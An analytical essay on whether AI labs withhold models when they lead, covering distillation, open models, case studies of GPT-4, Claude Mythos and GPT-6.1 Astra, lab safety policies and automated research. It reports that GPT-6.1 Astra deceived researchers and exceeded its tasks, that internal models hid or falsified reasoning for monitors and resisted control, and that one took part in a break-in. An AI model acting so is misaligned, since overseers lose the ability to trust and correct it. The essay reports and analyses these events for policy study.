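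Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese lab, MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (September 2026) names six Chinese companies that it says copied from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. It calls distillation the core of their strategy and says it let them develop models much faster and more cheaply. These are accusations from the injured companies and the US government, and they don't show how far behind the open models would be without copying.

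Distillation can make it worthwhile for a lab to hold back a small improvement, much as cannibalization can, but a large improvement is still worth selling quickly. Suppose a lab's public model is 10 points ahead of the best open model, and its internal model is 2 points better than the public one. The open model gains 1 point a month while its developers can copy only the old model, and 2 points a month once the new one is public. Each point of lead is again worth $4 a month per customer, and there are no other closed labs or later models. If the lab releases the internal model now, its premium starts at $48 a month and falls to zero over six months, earning $144 per customer in total. If it waits eight months, it earns $192 from the old model and then $16 from the new one, for a total of $208. If the internal model were instead 14 points better than the public one, releasing now would earn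 $576 and waiting eight months would earn $448.

Withholding protects a lab only if copiers can't get the same ability elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this by giving each route to an ability, such as independent research, theft or distillation, its own rate of success per year. The average delay is one divided by the sum of these rates.

Suppose an open lab would take a year on average to develop a capability through its own research (a rate of 1 per year), and six months by copying any one closed model that has it (a rate of 2). If only one closed lab has the capability and releases its model, the rates add up to 3, so the open lab takes four months on average. Withholding the model extends that to 12 months. If a second closed lab already sells an equally good model, the open lab can copy that one instead, so withholding extends the delay only from 2.4 months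 to four. A lab far ahead therefore gains eight months by withholding its model, while a lab with a close rival gains less than two.

Commey considers the benefit to society rather than the lab's profit. In his baseline, well-equipped attackers take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a withheld model, while defenders take 1.43 years. After a year, 61% of these attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50% of defenders. Withholding the model therefore hinders defenders more than these attackers, but it may still be justified because it also keeps the model from less capable criminals who have no other way to get one.

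The rates in that baseline are illustrative, and a recent case suggests that substitutes can arrive sooner. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American lab reported in September 2026 that an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, the restricted model Anthropic had announced five months earlier.

### Selling a model while making it harder to copy

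Labs can limit distillation without withholding a model. They can block suspicious accounts and hide the model's reasoning, which is valuable to a copier because it shows how the model reached its answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in July 2026, that manipulated OpenAI's models into revealing this reasoning.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the amount of data copiers collected by around 90% to 99%. If that lasts, it weakens the case for withholding models, since a lab could sell its model and still keep most of its lead. But Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that copiers can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which are hard for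 labs to control.

It is too early to see an effect on the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out three weeks after Anthropic's announcement and was closer to the frontier than Kimi K3 had been, but Moonshot must have gathered most of the model's training data before the announcement.

### Will open models stay open?

Open models can limit closed labs' prices only while someone keeps paying to train new ones and giving them away. Airbnb and DoorDash told House investigators that they had paid nothing to the developers of the Chinese models they use.

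*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its cost to a developer. It concludes that developers must expect a later reward, mainly from learning how others adapt their models and using that to improve the next generation. However, Jamison and Yu infer this reward from the fact that companies publish their models, assuming that publishing is profitable. A government subsidy or a wish for influence could also explain why companies publish. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Habibi, which found that the incentive to publish a model may weaken as the model approaches the frontier.

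Some companies have followed that pattern. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but Epoch AI lists Meta's stronger Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through an API. Alibaba built its reputation on open models, yet Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that the company had launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights. Amazon, which is further behind, published Ergo's weights in December. Moonshot is an exception. Its open Kimi K2.6 scored 152 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, slightly above the 149 scored by Qwen 3.6 Plus, which Alibaba kept closed.

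Companies can also charge more without closing their models completely. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla calls the first list-price increase for an open model. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that new licenses require some large businesses to negotiate separate terms. It also says the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

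State of AI's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* argues that a lab that keeps its weights closed may protect its lead but lose developers to models built elsewhere. Because published weights can't be recalled, Kimi K3.1 Pro would continue to limit what closed labs can charge for routine work even if Moonshot stopped publishing weights. But the premium those labs charge for harder work would stop shrinking, and a lab with a better internal model could wait longer to release it.

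## What have AI labs done when they believed they were ahead?

A lab may keep a model internal because no rival is close, because the model is unsafe, or because it costs too much to run or needs more chips than the lab has. Each reason predicts a different release time. If the reason is a lead, the lab should release the model once a rival catches up. If the reason is safety, it should release the model when its safeguards work, whatever rivals are doing. If the reason is cost or a chip shortage, it should wait until the model gets cheaper to run or new chips arrive.

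| Model | Held back | Apparent lead | Stated reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | About September 2022 to March 14, 2023 | About a year, in hindsight | Safety testing | General release |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | From February 24, 2026 | Seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity | Danger of cyberattacks | Partners got access in April, and Fable 5 went on general release on June 9 |
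| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Canceled by September 28, 2026 | Little or none | Fell short of OpenAI's safety standard | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17 |
| Newer models at both labs | Still internal in late November 2026 | Unknown | Staff doubt that they can control them | None yet |

### GPT-4

OpenAI had GPT-4 for roughly six months before it launched the model, and no other lab matched it on Epoch AI's index for about a year after the launch. But OpenAI didn't know it had so much time. According to insiders, it heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and hurried to launch a product first.

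That product was ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, a weaker model than the one OpenAI was testing internally. So OpenAI responded to a feared rival without releasing its best model. One of the main benefits of a large internal lead may be that, if a competitor appears, the lab can launch its second-best model and keep working on the best one.

In hindsight, OpenAI could have kept GPT-4 internal until early 2024 and still launched it before any rival had an equal model. It may have released the model sooner because it overestimated its rivals, wanted the revenue, or had finished testing. Safety testing explains the six-month delay reasonably well, since testers had access to the model for that long. But there is no public evidence that OpenAI lengthened or shortened the tests because of a rival, so we can't tell from this case whether a smaller lead would have shortened the delay.

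### Claude Mythos and Fable

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, its staff had been using an early version for six weeks. Anthropic wrote in the system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, that it was not making the model generally available because of its "large increase in capabilities." Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, and says more than 40 other organizations also got access. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in important software.

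Anthropic included Google, one of its main rivals, among the partners, so it probably wasn't mainly trying to hide the model from competitors, although Google also sells access to Claude through its cloud business. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million of free use, which makes quick profit an unlikely motive.

In an April statement that Willison quoted, Anthropic also said it hoped eventually to offer models of this class to all its users, but would first test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model. Willison found the security risks credible and called the extra time for defenders "a reasonable trade-off". Anthropic launched Opus 4.7 nine days later and Claude Fable 5, its first public model of the Mythos class, on June 9. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards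 good enough.

Mythos 5 went to partners, and Fable 5 is the version with added safeguards. Separate AI systems check requests to Fable for signs of hacking, dangerous biology or chemistry, or distillation. If they find any, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's launch announcement reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outsiders had searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, but the UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress toward one in a short test.

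Anthropic hurried to launch Fable even though, by its own account, it was the best model available on nearly every benchmark Anthropic tested. The company wrote that it wanted to release Fable safely "as soon as we could, even at the cost of overly broad safeguards", and for the time being it sent most biology and chemistry questions, including harmless ones, to a weaker model. A lab with no competitive pressure could have spent another two months making the safeguards more precise. Anthropic may have been worried about OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which came out a month later, or wanted a strong launch soon after filing for a stock market listing.

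US export controls interrupted the launch on June 12 by barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. This gap of almost three weeks is therefore not evidence of how Anthropic used its lead.

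### Was Anthropic short of computing power?

Some skeptics thought Anthropic had restricted Mythos because it couldn't serve more customers. Dave Lee wrote in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (2026) that this accusation was growing louder by May, partly because Anthropic's services had become unreliable. Anthropic maintained that safety was its only motive. OpenAI told investors that Anthropic lacked the computing power for a model of that size, according to Adepu in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*, but OpenAI was competing for the same investors and customers.

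An AI-generated article, Smith's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Compute Needs Delay Release, 'Spud' Likely First*, describes a leaked note in which Anthropic called Mythos too expensive for general release. The article is weak evidence by itself, but the launch price supports its account. Anthropic charged partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6.

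Computing power was still scarce in June, so Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks, after which subscribers would have to pay extra until it had more capacity. This shows that a lab can sell a model even when it can't offer it to everyone. Anthropic could have done the same in April by charging the public $25 and $125 and limiting each customer's use. A shortage of chips therefore doesn't explain why Anthropic refused most customers at any price.

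The cost of running the model may still have affected the date. Fable 5 launched at $10 and $50, 60% less than Mythos Preview, and was at least as strong. If the lower price reflected lower running costs, a model of that strength became much cheaper to serve at about the time the safeguards were ready, so we can't tell from the dates whether Anthropic was waiting for the safeguards or for the lower costs.

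Later events favor the safety explanation, at least for Mythos, the version without the full safeguards. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 was on general release while Mythos 5.1 was still only for vetted partners. OpenAI caught up that week with GPT-6 Astra, yet Anthropic kept the same division when it launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. If Anthropic had restricted Mythos only because it was ahead, it should have lifted the restriction once OpenAI caught up. This evidence is weaker if OpenAI restricts the same abilities in its own models, because Anthropic then loses few customers by restricting Mythos.

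Others suspected that Anthropic's warnings were a way to promote its models. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathizes with these cynics and points out how soon Fable followed. The AI newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* mentions the same suspicion, but calls it reasonable to restrict the full model and sell a version with safeguards while security teams prepare. Fable's release in June doesn't settle the argument, because it is consistent both with Anthropic having exaggerated the danger and with it having finished the safeguards it promised in April.

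Anthropic's lead probably meant that it lost less business by delaying Mythos Preview. The model was well ahead of GPT-5.5 in cybersecurity, so customers who wanted that level of ability couldn't get it from OpenAI either, and Anthropic could sell them Opus 4.7 in the meantime. Anthropic never gave its lead as a reason for the delay, and nobody outside the company can know whether it would have waited if a rival had had an equal model on the market.

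### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was barely ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22. OpenAI was planning to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). People expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

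OpenAI canceled the launch of its newest model after tests in which the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers, and took actions beyond the tasks they gave it. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

OpenAI held back its best model even though its rivals were very close. The simple claim about leads, that a lab with close rivals has to release its best model, doesn't predict this. A shortage of computing power is an unlikely explanation, because OpenAI had launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, six days before it confirmed the cancellation.

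The decision makes more sense when we include the costs of a bad launch. In the opening example, a lab with a close rival gained $800 million by releasing its model, at a cost of $600 million. If managers also expected the model's faults to cost the business $300 million through angry customers, lawsuits and repairs, the total cost would be $900 million, and they should hold the model back even with the rival close behind. An agent that uses apps without permission is a poor product as well as a safety problem, so a purely commercial lab might have made the same choice.

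OpenAI also had less to lose from cancelling GPT-6.1 because it could keep selling a competitive model while it worked on the next one. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and businesses were adopting it quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 50 days after the cancellation became public, so if GPT-6.1 would otherwise have launched in mid-October, OpenAI gave up about a month of sales of a better model.

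OpenAI's decision to cancel the model shows that close competition doesn't always force a release. Canceling would have been harder if OpenAI had been clearly behind and losing customers, and a lab six months behind might have released a model with the same faults.

### Models that staff think are unsafe to release

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than anything they sold. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates said that many employees no longer believed the labs could release these models safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). They said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and the most advanced ones had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for human monitors.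 Some staff wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even when that was costly. Anthropic had already delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security. Six days after the report, it announced that it would delay its latest model by at least six weeks (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

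The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than others are. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the research staff or most of it. Both companies also benefit if investors think they have something much better in reserve. But they do seem to have such models. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The proof is evidence of how capable the model is, but not of how dangerous it is.

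A lead over the other lab can't easily explain why both companies are waiting, because their public models are roughly level, both have stronger unreleased ones, and neither can see what the other has. Economic models of preemption predict that both labs would hurry if each feared that the other was about to launch. But in those models, two firms may also wait and launch together much later if the gain from going first is small enough. A lab gains little by being first to release an AI model that might escape its control. Each lab may also guess that the other has the same problem and won't launch soon.

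That kind of waiting could end suddenly. Once one lab is satisfied with its safeguards and launches, the other has to compete with a much better model, whether or not its own is ready. Some employees who spoke to Axios feared that executives would then put profits first.

According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety failures, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If a model is dangerous because it might act on its own, keeping it from customers removes only part of the danger, and the lab can still use it for research. A lab that wanted to keep its best model for itself could also cite safety, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the concern was real. They could check whether the lab also restricts its own staff's use, as a lab that is really worried should.

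### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

Some labs have written down in advance how their rivals should affect their safety decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks from its models, defines two levels of dangerous ability, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it promises safeguards during development too, even if it never plans to release the model.

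In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its safety requirements, saying it may adjust them if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

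Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and asked Max Tegmark for comment. He heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risks. The obvious worry is a race to the bottom. For example, if one lab's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 80%, the first lab could relax its own to 85% and still be more protective than its rival. If every lab had the same clause, the least careful one would largely determine how strict the others had to be.

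The argument for the clause is that the first lab's strictness achieves less once the rival's model is available, because anyone the first lab turns away can go to the rival. The strength of this argument depends on how many of them would. An expert attacker would probably switch at once, but some people might not bother, and others might need an ability that only the first lab's model has.

The clause is relevant only to a lab with close rivals, since a lab that is far ahead has no comparable rival system to cite. In that sense, it fits the claim that a lead reduces the pressure. But OpenAI kept to its standard for GPT-6.1 Astra even though Anthropic was level with it. The clause would have been hard to invoke in that case, because Anthropic had its own safeguards.

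OpenAI has kept changing its policy. In May 2026, it still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August, it considered the original version, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for AI systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

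### Anthropic's promise to wait while it is ahead

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organization GovAI, explains that early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company, regardless of what its rivals did, to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with weaker ones that depend on what its competitors do.

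Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, defends the change. If one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore has separate commitments for different situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
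|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Match or exceed those measures, and delay until it does |
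| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a close competitor with weak safety measures. Anthropic makes no specific promise to delay in that situation, which is probably the most dangerous one, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too and clarified in April that it is free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

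Under the policy in the first row, a lab far ahead has to delay both development and release, because its lead gives it time to be careful. The promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The claim about AI labs raises the more usual worry that a lab far ahead will keep its best model because it can profit from using it alone.

The first row may already apply. A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research doubles the pace of AI progress. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) quotes the filing in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* and notes that a day earlier Anthropic had said that Mythos 5.2 itself probably didn't meet the threshold. METR, in its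 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

The other half of the condition is much harder to meet, because Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. OpenAI matched Fable 5.2 within eight days and reportedly has much stronger models internally, so the promise to wait probably doesn't bind Anthropic in December 2026. It may never bind Anthropic, because labs can't see each other's internal models. Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

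Anthropic also decides for itself whether it is ahead. If a delay were becoming expensive, its managers would have a reason to conclude that a rival was close behind, and outsiders couldn't easily prove them wrong. A stricter rule would make Anthropic wait unless there was clear evidence that a rival was about to catch up.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that a leading company can do more to pull the rest of the industry toward safer practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. He writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The Mythos delay may be an example, but a lab that believes its lead makes the world safer also has a principled reason not to delay a release so long that it loses that lead.

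## Does automated research lengthen the leader's lead?

A lab that withholds a model can still use it to build the next one. If AI systems do a large share of that work (automated AI research), the leader might pull away from labs with weaker models. This depends on how much its research speeds up and whether its rivals' research speeds up too.

### Months and points

At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured on its capabilities index, a three-month lead is worth 3.5 points.

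If every lab's progress triples to 42 points a year, a three-month lead equals 10.5 points, which is more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This assumes that each lab speeds up when its own models reach a certain level, so the follower repeats the leader's progress three months later. If all labs speed up on the same day, perhaps because they all start using the same tool, the gap stays at 3.5 points and the follower can cover it in one month.

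If only the leader doubles its pace for six months, it gains 14 points while the follower gains seven, and the gap grows from 3.5 points to 10.5. The follower would need nine months at its old pace to cover that.

| Who speeds up | Gap afterwards | Calendar lead |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.5 points | 3 months |
| Every lab triples its pace on the same day | 3.5 points | 1 month |
| Each lab triples its pace on reaching the same capability | 10.5 points | 3 months |
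| Only the leader doubles its pace, for six months | 10.5 points | 9 months |

As the third row illustrates, if a lab's pace depends only on how good its own models are, the follower reaches every level exactly three months after the leader, however fast progress becomes. Automated research then widens the gap in capability, but the lead in time stays at three months.

The leader gains time as well only if it has an advantage that the follower won't have three months later, such as more chips or a method that nobody else finds. The last row assumes such an advantage. If the leader had none, the follower would have an equally good model halfway through the six months and would speed up too.

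### How much faster is research now?

OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without anyone stepping in. That was up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the improvement may come from choosing tasks better.

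*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). The OpenAI staff interviewed for the study credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

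Choosing the right experiment is harder to measure than completing a task. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model or expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments on a single chip for up to 40 hours. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert on each problem, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

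That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so a lab with a three-month lead could get twice as much from each hour of experiments. But the quality of the final results, regardless of how quickly a model reached them, has doubled only every 14.6 months. At that rate, a lab with a three-month lead would get final results about 15% better than its rivals'.

The problems were easier to score than most frontier research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or slightly more, though with only four problems the result was not statistically significant. They also classified 540 of the models' submissions and found no newly invented methods, but they found none in the human submissions either.

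*TasteVal* gives everyone the problem in advance, so it doesn't test whether a model can choose one worth solving. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer to testing this in *TASTE*, where they asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time.

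Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

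As a standard test, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic set the goal and the measure of success beforehand, and it reports that Claude is still much weaker than people at choosing goals.

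### The speed of a whole lab

None of these figures measures how much faster a whole lab makes progress, because a lab also has to choose problems, wait for training runs and check results. If coding is half of the work and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 56% as long, so the lab is only 1.8 times as fast. Thomas Kwa of METR has used a more detailed model to examine what the eightfold increase in code implies for research, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

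METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring a whole lab. After spending 11 weeks interviewing Anthropic employees and studying internal data, METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

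METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. It couldn't test this directly by comparing Anthropic with an identical lab that didn't use AI. Outsiders also can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. A three-month lead would then cover at least a quarter of the remaining time and a larger share of the remaining progress.

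Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is more skeptical. He looked at how long a task can be before an AI model's success rate falls below 80%. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's internal data, and 41 times as long as those based on Google's data. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts based on benchmarks, including METR's estimate if it is taken as a measure of real research. But Naam had little data from Anthropic, so he can't rule out that it is ahead of the other two.

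The public standings suggest that Anthropic has not sped up alone. If it had doubled its pace from 14 points a year while its rivals stayed at 14, it would have gained 14 points on them in a year. But Claude Fable 5.2 was only five points above OpenAI's best public model, and OpenAI caught up within eight days. Anthropic could have started the year behind, or its earlier pace could have been below 14 points, but it is more likely that its rivals sped up too.

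Other figures fit this explanation. Epoch AI scored Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154 in November 2025 and Fable 5.2 at 174 a year later. That is a rise of 20 points instead of the usual 14, although Epoch AI sometimes re-estimates the scale. METR found a similar speedup when it included models from all developers, with progress becoming 1.4 times as fast.

### Chips, staff and stolen models

Computing power can limit how much a lab gains from better AI researchers. Suppose that labs spend half of each research project waiting for training runs. The leader's agents make the other half ten times as fast, while the follower's agents make it three times as fast. Overall, the leader then works 1.8 times as fast as before, and the follower 1.5 times. The leader ends up only about a fifth faster than the follower, and a follower with more chips could make up the difference by shortening its training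 runs.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that computing power could become a more important limit as others disappear, and that it expected the tasks hardest to automate to become bottlenecks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop research from accelerating further. One could still emerge, and better choices of experiment would meanwhile get more out of the same chips.

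A shortage of chips can also protect the leader. By October, an average OpenAI researcher's agents ran for a combined 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day. A follower with equally good agents but fewer chips couldn't run as many.

Ideas also spread between labs through published papers and employees who change jobs. If a leader tries 20 ideas for every one that works, a rival that learns which one worked can skip 19 failed experiments. Anthropic evidently takes this seriously, since it told METR it had redacted information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Automation could make such leaks less common if agents do more of the work and fewer people know the details. But each leak could also reveal more, because one person supervising dozens of agents may know the results of far more experiments.

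A thief who copied the leader's weights would immediately match the leader's capability, but would still need chips to run the model and the skill to train a better one. If the leader improved by 28 points a year and the thief by only 14, the leader would be 3.5 points ahead again after three months. A thief with plenty of chips could use the stolen model to speed up its own research and stay much closer.

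### Buying the leader's model

A follower may be able to benefit from the leader's automated research without stealing anything. Suppose the leader uses each generation of its model to help build the next, then sells access to the third. A follower can buy access and use that model as a researcher to help build a fourth, without having paid to develop the first three. If this works, the leader's research lead helps everyone who can afford its product.

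A well-funded follower could afford to use the leader's agents. OpenAI valued its median researcher's daily use of agents at $2,400, based on the prices it charges customers. A follower with 200 researchers who each used that much on 250 days a year would pay $120 million a year. Some of that money would be profit for the leader, which could spend it on more research.

However, a customer can only send requests to the model and doesn't get its trained parameters, so the customer has to build its own model of similar quality before it can overtake the leader. It can shorten the work by distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of the leader's model, but it still doesn't get the leader's training data, code or records of failed experiments.

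Zach Mink, also writing for The Rundown AI, points out that frontier labs get early access to strong models and so have time to work out how best to use them in research. The labs can also afford to run these models on a large scale. A follower that buys access on launch day still has to learn what the leader's staff worked out months earlier.

The leader could also forbid customers to use its model to build a competing one. This would be hard to enforce, because debugging a training run for a rival lab looks much like ordinary software work, and a rival could buy access through another company. The leader could instead limit how much each customer uses. A limit would hinder rivals more if automated research needs thousands of agents at once, but it would turn away some of the leader's best-paying customers.

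A more reliable defense is to keep the best model internal for a while and sell a weaker one. The leader could also sell narrow models that are good at customers' work but poor at AI research, or sell finished products instead of access to the model that made them.

To see how long the leader would have to wait, suppose it is three months ahead and finishes a model that doubles its pace to 28 points a year. The follower's pace also doubles once it can buy that model or has built an equally good one, which would take it three months.

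| Delay before the leader sells the model | Gap once both labs have sped up | Calendar lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 points | 1.5 months |
| 1 month | 4.7 points | 2 months |
| 3 months or more | 7 points | 3 months |

If the leader sells the model immediately, its calendar lead halves, because the follower gets a better research tool three months before it could have built one. Waiting three months keeps the lead at its original length. Waiting longer doesn't lengthen the lead, because by then the follower has an equally good model of its own.

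The follower gains less than this if it lacks the chips or skill to use the model well, and nothing if its own internal model is already as good. OpenAI and Anthropic are roughly level in December 2026, so neither could speed up its research much by buying the other's public model. A lab a year behind could gain a lot, but it also has further to go before it threatens the leader.

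## What do models of AI races say about leads and hidden progress?

If automated research helps a leader widen its lead, the leader could use the extra time to be more careful, or it could go even faster. In most formal models of AI races, players choose how fast to develop AI or how much effort to spend on safety. Very few include the choice of when to release it.

### Safety effort in a close race

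*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

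If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams. (If Δ is larger than e, the leader is completely safe.) If the leader's safety level is s, the second team can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to the second team, or undercut it by lowering its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ. The second team gains nothing by undercutting as long as s is no more than Δ/e. With an enmity of 0.5, a team with a lead of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.8, and a team with a lead of 0.1 chooses 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

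More teams make this race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer together. If capabilities are random between 0 and 1 and e is 1, the average gap between the top two is a third with two teams and a sixth with five, so the chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed.

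Both models are about safety effort in a race with a single prize. According to the formula from Armstrong and colleagues, a lab exactly level with its rival takes no precautions. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that the formula exaggerates. Unlike a team in this race, a real lab can try again with its next model.

### Deploying now or waiting

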